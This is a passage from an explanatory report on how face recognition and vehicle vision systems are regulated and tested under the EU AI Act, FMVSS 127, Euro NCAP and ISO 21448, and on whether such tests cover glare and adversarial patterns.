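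For face recognition, the duty mainly covers remote identification, such as a police search or a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The Act excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so phone unlocking and a bank's selfie check generally fall outside Article 15. FIDO's certification covers these one-to-one checks, which have the most developed tests for fakes. The searches that Article 15 covers have no comparable certification.

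Article 15 also sets no minimum accuracy or maximum attack success rate. Providers of remote identification systems may assess their own systems if they fully apply official European standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them. Tekeste and colleagues note that regulations and standards in general provide no direct technical assurance of robustness. These rules can require a company to check its system, but the value of the check depends on the test used.

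The Act also bars police who search recorded images from relying solely on the software's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. This rule resembles the American corroboration rules but applies across the EU.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

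### Known fakes and new patterns

By the time Article 15 applies, companies will need a way to show that their systems can resist adversarial examples. Existing certifications do little to show this. FIDO's list of example fakes contains prints, screens, masks and deepfakes, but no glasses, makeup or patches with a computed pattern. Testing against a fixed list of fakes also doesn't show whether a system can resist an attacker who keeps changing a pattern until it works.

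As far as is known, no official scheme described here requires testers to compute a new pattern to fool the product, though some include related steps. FIDO's four tailored fakes depend on the product's technology, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a section on repeated testing to find effective fakes. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, includes a search for vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems Part 3*, now under revision, applies that scheme to fake-face detection.

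Testers have good reasons to use a fixed list of attacks. Buyers can compare two products only if both faced the same attacks, and ISO/IEC notes that a tester's experience can dramatically change an attack's success rate. In an open-ended test, a product might fail only because its tester was more skilled. A fixed list also limits the amount of testing. ISO/IEC estimates that existing materials could produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would not apply to new materials. Biometric Update reports that European specialists are discussing a minimum list of injection attack methods, which would give vendors and regulators a common basis for judging risk.

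These arguments justify a fixed test as a minimum, but not as the only test. A laboratory could also give skilled testers a set number of days to defeat the product by any method, then report what worked and how much effort it took. Such results would be a poor way to rank products, but a buyer would learn more from them about how well the product resists a determined attacker than from a perfect score against known fakes.

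The existing error rates would also work for new attacks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used FIDO's test requirements and ISO's measures for their Ghost Attack, although FIDO's example fakes do not include a reflection in glass. Keeping the list of fakes up to date is harder. FIDO did not add deepfake videos to its tests until August 2023.

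## How are vehicle vision systems tested, and what must they pass?

Carmakers face three kinds of requirement. Braking tests check how the whole car behaves on a track. Engineering standards set out how a maker should look for hazards and justify its design. Once a car is on sale, regulators collect crash reports and can order recalls. None of the rules and tests described here requires testing with a pattern designed to mislead a camera, and the main braking tests also avoid low sun and fog.

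### The US braking rule

Most new American cars already brake automatically in an emergency. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 makers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit the feature to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets out how well the braking must work.

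The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes these tests with another vehicle ahead:

| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the tested car, no driver braking | Speed if the driver brakes after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Braking, 12 to 40 metres ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

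To pass, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead. It must also avoid an adult dummy, in daylight and in the dark, and a child dummy that crosses from behind an obstruction in daylight. For the dark tests, the light on the track can be at most 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon, and testers use the low and high beams separately.

NHTSA can choose any speed within most of these ranges, so a maker can't tune its software to a single speed. But the surroundings hardly change. The track is dry, straight and nearly flat, and the car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight.

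The rule also excludes the conditions in which cameras have the most trouble. All sensors must be clean, and testers may not run tests in rain, fog or smoke. They also may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction of travel.

Outside the test conditions, the main protection is a warning light. The system must continuously check for malfunctions, including performance lost to an obstructed sensor, and warn the driver. The rule doesn't define "obstructed", so it is unclear whether glare counts.

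In one test, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadworks, which radar can mistake for an obstacle. Any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. Although the plate is an ordinary object, the test sets a precedent for checking whether something harmless can trick a sensor.

### A deadline that may move

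The automatic emergency braking rule is due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver.

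Carmakers had objected from the start, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 along with several manufacturers. NHTSA clarified the warning-signal requirements and corrected one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The group's president, John Bozzella, called NHTSA's response "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The group sued in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

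The results for 2025 models support the makers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, since pedestrians are already exposed to the weakness the tests found. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found the delay especially puzzling because the same government department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

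### Euro NCAP's larger grid

Euro NCAP gives new cars star ratings for safety. A poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market, but makers care about the ratings because buyers see them.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in use since January 2026, covers collisions with cars, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. In one scenario, a child steps out from behind parked cars as the tested car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, by day or at night. Each scenario has a grid of speeds and, usually, points of impact.

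A car can earn partial marks even if it collides. In the 60 km/h test with a stationary car ahead, it gets full marks for stopping in time, three quarters for hitting the target at 10 km/h or less, and none for hitting it at more than 30 km/h. FMVSS 127 would count any contact as a failure.

Testing the whole grid would take too long, so the maker first predicts the result for every cell. Euro NCAP then picks a few cells at random, usually three from the main part of the grid and two from a harder part, and the laboratory tests them. If the maker provided no simulations to support its predictions, one failure out of three reduces the score for that part to 67%, and two failures reduce it to zero.

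With these penalties, exaggerating lowers a maker's score on average. Suppose a car would score zero in 20% of the cells and full marks in the rest. A maker that reported this honestly would get 80%. A maker that claimed full marks everywhere would pass all three checks 51% of the time and fail exactly one 38% of the time, for an average score of about 77%.

### Tuning to the test

In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge that carmakers can tune a car to do well in a narrow set of tests without making it equally reliable on the road. Two of them work for Euro NCAP. In exploratory tests, they changed small details of a standard scenario, such as by adding traffic cones along the car's path or parking a vehicle at the roadside. Some cars that did well in the standard scenario braked much less effectively after these changes.

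This is direct evidence from complete cars, from an organisation with an interest in defending its own tests. But the main comparison covered only four unnamed vehicles and gave broad categories of impact instead of exact rates, so it shows that small changes can defeat some cars, but not how common the problem is.

Euro NCAP responded by enlarging its grids of test cases. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases, and now has 11 speeds and seven points of impact. Euro NCAP also added "robustness layers", which are small changes to a standard scenario. Some alter the target's speed, starting position or direction, and laboratories check these on the track. Others alter things that can affect the sensors, such as weather, clothing or glare.

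Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's own data from real driving for most of the sensor changes. It can ask a laboratory to check some of them, including headlamp glare, but the protocol has no test-track check for low sun. As in the US rule, the standard tests exclude rain and fog, and testers don't drive towards or away from direct sunlight.

A carmaker could ignore low sun and lose very few points. In the scenario with a stationary car ahead, eight robustness layers are worth 0.15 points in total, so low sun is worth about 0.02 of the 60 points available for frontal collisions. Across all the scenarios, it would add only about one point of the 60.

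Palao and colleagues concede that the programme "is not fully independent" where it relies on manufacturers' data, and that a car can still get a good rating with limited robustness. They expect robustness to count for more in future versions. The next major update is planned for 2029.

Euro NCAP has also started checking on real roads whether cars report the correct speed limit, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Road tests should expose a sign reader to worn, tilted and partly hidden signs that a test track may lack. They would include an altered sign only if the car happened to pass one.

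### Standards for the engineering process

A track test can cover only a few situations, so other standards deal with how a maker finds and controls hazards during development.

| Standard | What it covers | What the maker has to show about perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although no component has broken | Which conditions make the sensors or software inadequate, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
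| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | That the training and test data suit the intended use, and that the trained model meets its safety requirements |
| UL 4600 (first published in 2020) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | A safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, that covers what the perception software may miss |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronics | Who might attack the relevant systems, how feasible each attack is, what harm it could do and how the design reduces the risk |
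| UN Regulation 155 (in force since 2021) | Legal approval of vehicle cybersecurity | That the maker has a working process for managing attacks and has applied it to the vehicle |

Of these, only Regulation 155 is itself law, and only in places that apply it, such as the EU but not the United States. Carmakers can follow the others voluntarily or because a customer or regulator expects it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law.

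None of the five sets a minimum detection rate, which is reasonable because a parking aid and a driverless taxi need very different ones. But this leaves the maker to choose both the target and the method of reaching it, so an outsider can judge the result only by seeing the maker's reasoning and data.

None of these standards clearly covers an altered road sign. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the vehicle. Regulation 155's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A maker could reasonably put a misleading sign in the same category. The regulation also requires makers to test their security measures, but lets them decide which attacks to try.

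### A worked example: low sun hides a stopped car

ISO 21448 is the most relevant standard for glare. Suppose a manufacturer applies it to a driver assistance system that relies on one forward camera. As the car drives towards a low sun, glare washes out the camera's image, and the software fails to detect a car stopped in the lane.

The maker starts by describing the triggering condition, the circumstances that expose the weakness. A useful description would give the sun's height and direction, the state of the windscreen, and the colour and distance of the stopped car, because "glare" alone is too vague to test. The maker should also look for related conditions it has not thought of, such as sunlight reflected from a wet road.

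Next, it estimates how often the condition would lead to a crash. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven by a million cars | 12,000 km each | 12 billion km |
| Distance driven towards low sun | 1% of the total | 120 million km |
| Stopped cars in the lane ahead | One every 1,000 km | 120,000 |
| Stopped cars the software misses | 5% | 6,000 |
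| Crashes because the driver doesn't brake in time either | 1% of the misses | 60 |

The maker then needs an acceptance criterion, which is the highest risk it will tolerate. It might require the car to do better than similar cars without the system, and calculate that this allows six crashes a year from this cause. If drivers still fail to brake in 1% of cases, the software can miss at most 0.5% of the stopped cars.

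By the rule of 3 used in tests of face recognition, the maker needs about 600 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%. Ordinary driving would produce one such encounter every 100,000 km, so collecting 600 would take 60 million km. Driving only when the sun is low would reduce this to 600,000 km. Staging the encounters on a track would be much quicker, but 600 runs on one evening with the same target car would be far from independent, so the maker would have to vary the sun's height, the target and the dirt on the windscreen.

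If the software fails the test, the maker could improve the camera, add another sensor, prevent drivers from using the system in low sun, or have it warn them of glare. Suppose the software still misses 5% of the stopped cars, but detects the glare in 90% of those cases and warns drivers early enough that only 0.1% of them fail to brake, instead of 1%. The 5,400 misses with a warning would lead to about five crashes and the 600 without one to six, for a total of 11, which is still too high.

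The assumption that 1% of drivers fail to brake is the weakest part of this calculation, and it can't be checked by testing the camera. People pay less attention when a system usually works, and if 3% of them failed to brake, the original 60 crashes would become 180.

ISO 21448 therefore also covers monitoring after release. The cars can record a driver braking hard for a vehicle that the software detected late or not at all, although they can't directly record the missed detection. The time, place and direction of travel then show where the sun was. If the software met its target, the fleet would have about 600 misses a year, or 50 a month, so 100 in one month would be a clear reason to investigate.

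Crash counts take longer to reveal a problem. At six crashes a year, spread evenly, the maker would expect 1.5 in the first three months. Five or more in that period would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

### Oversight after sale

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. Safety therefore depends heavily on finding problems afterwards.

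Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance systems that control both steering and speed. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must also report some less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles. NHTSA can use the reports to open a defect investigation, as it has for Tesla and Waymo. A maker that decides a safety defect exists must notify the agency within five working days and then offer a remedy.

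These reports don't include the distance driven, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them alone. They are also limited to what the company knows. For example, a report can record that it was sunny without showing whether the sun blinded the camera.

European countries and others that apply the UN's vehicle regulations require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. It requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. This requirement addresses glare more directly than FMVSS 127's warning light does, but it applies to far fewer cars.

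The UN forum that writes these regulations has also prepared a broader one for automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. It would bring the three kinds of requirement together in one approval, combining a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reporting after sale.

American policy is moving towards fewer design requirements. The Department of Transportation has proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Removing the pedal takes away a person's usual way of correcting the software when it misses something, though a driverless car may not need one. The change is therefore easier to justify if the car has passed a demanding test of what it can detect.

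### Could these tests include misleading patterns?

Euro NCAP already has most of what a laboratory would need to test whether a printed pattern can fool a vehicle's vision system. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact positions for bins, poles, bollards, parked bicycles and other ordinary objects near a pedestrian's or cyclist's path. A laboratory could specify the position of a pattern designed to fool the system in the same way, then compare the result with a run using a random pattern of the same size and a run with no pattern.

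Researchers have proposed ways to score the result. The NDSS 2025 measures cover a car's whole approach to a sign, so they are better suited to a safety rating than the share of video frames in which an attack works. The 2025 review *SoK* rates each error that an attack causes by properties such as how precisely the attacker controls it and how long it lasts. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can get at most a medium rating for continuity, though a tracker may later turn its effect into a continuous error.

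A tester could use these ratings to choose which attacks to try on a real car. They would be less useful for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network may do everything from interpreting the image to choosing a path. The review does not cover these systems. A track test avoids this problem because it measures only what the car does. Palao and colleagues make the same argument for judging behaviour without asking which part of the software failed.

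Choosing the pattern would be harder, for the same reasons as choosing fakes for face recognition tests. Makers could train their software to ignore a published pattern, while secret patterns that changed often would make ratings from different years hard to compare. A pattern designed on an open model might also fail on a particular car because it transferred poorly, and the car's rating would then overstate its robustness.

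Euro NCAP's selection criteria are another obstacle. The organisation chose test variations that are relevant to the causes of real crashes, challenge current cars, and are easy to repeat. A printed pattern could be challenging and repeatable, but there is no documented case of one contributing to a crash on a public road. Low sun has contributed to real crashes, but a laboratory can't easily reproduce the same sunlight for every car.
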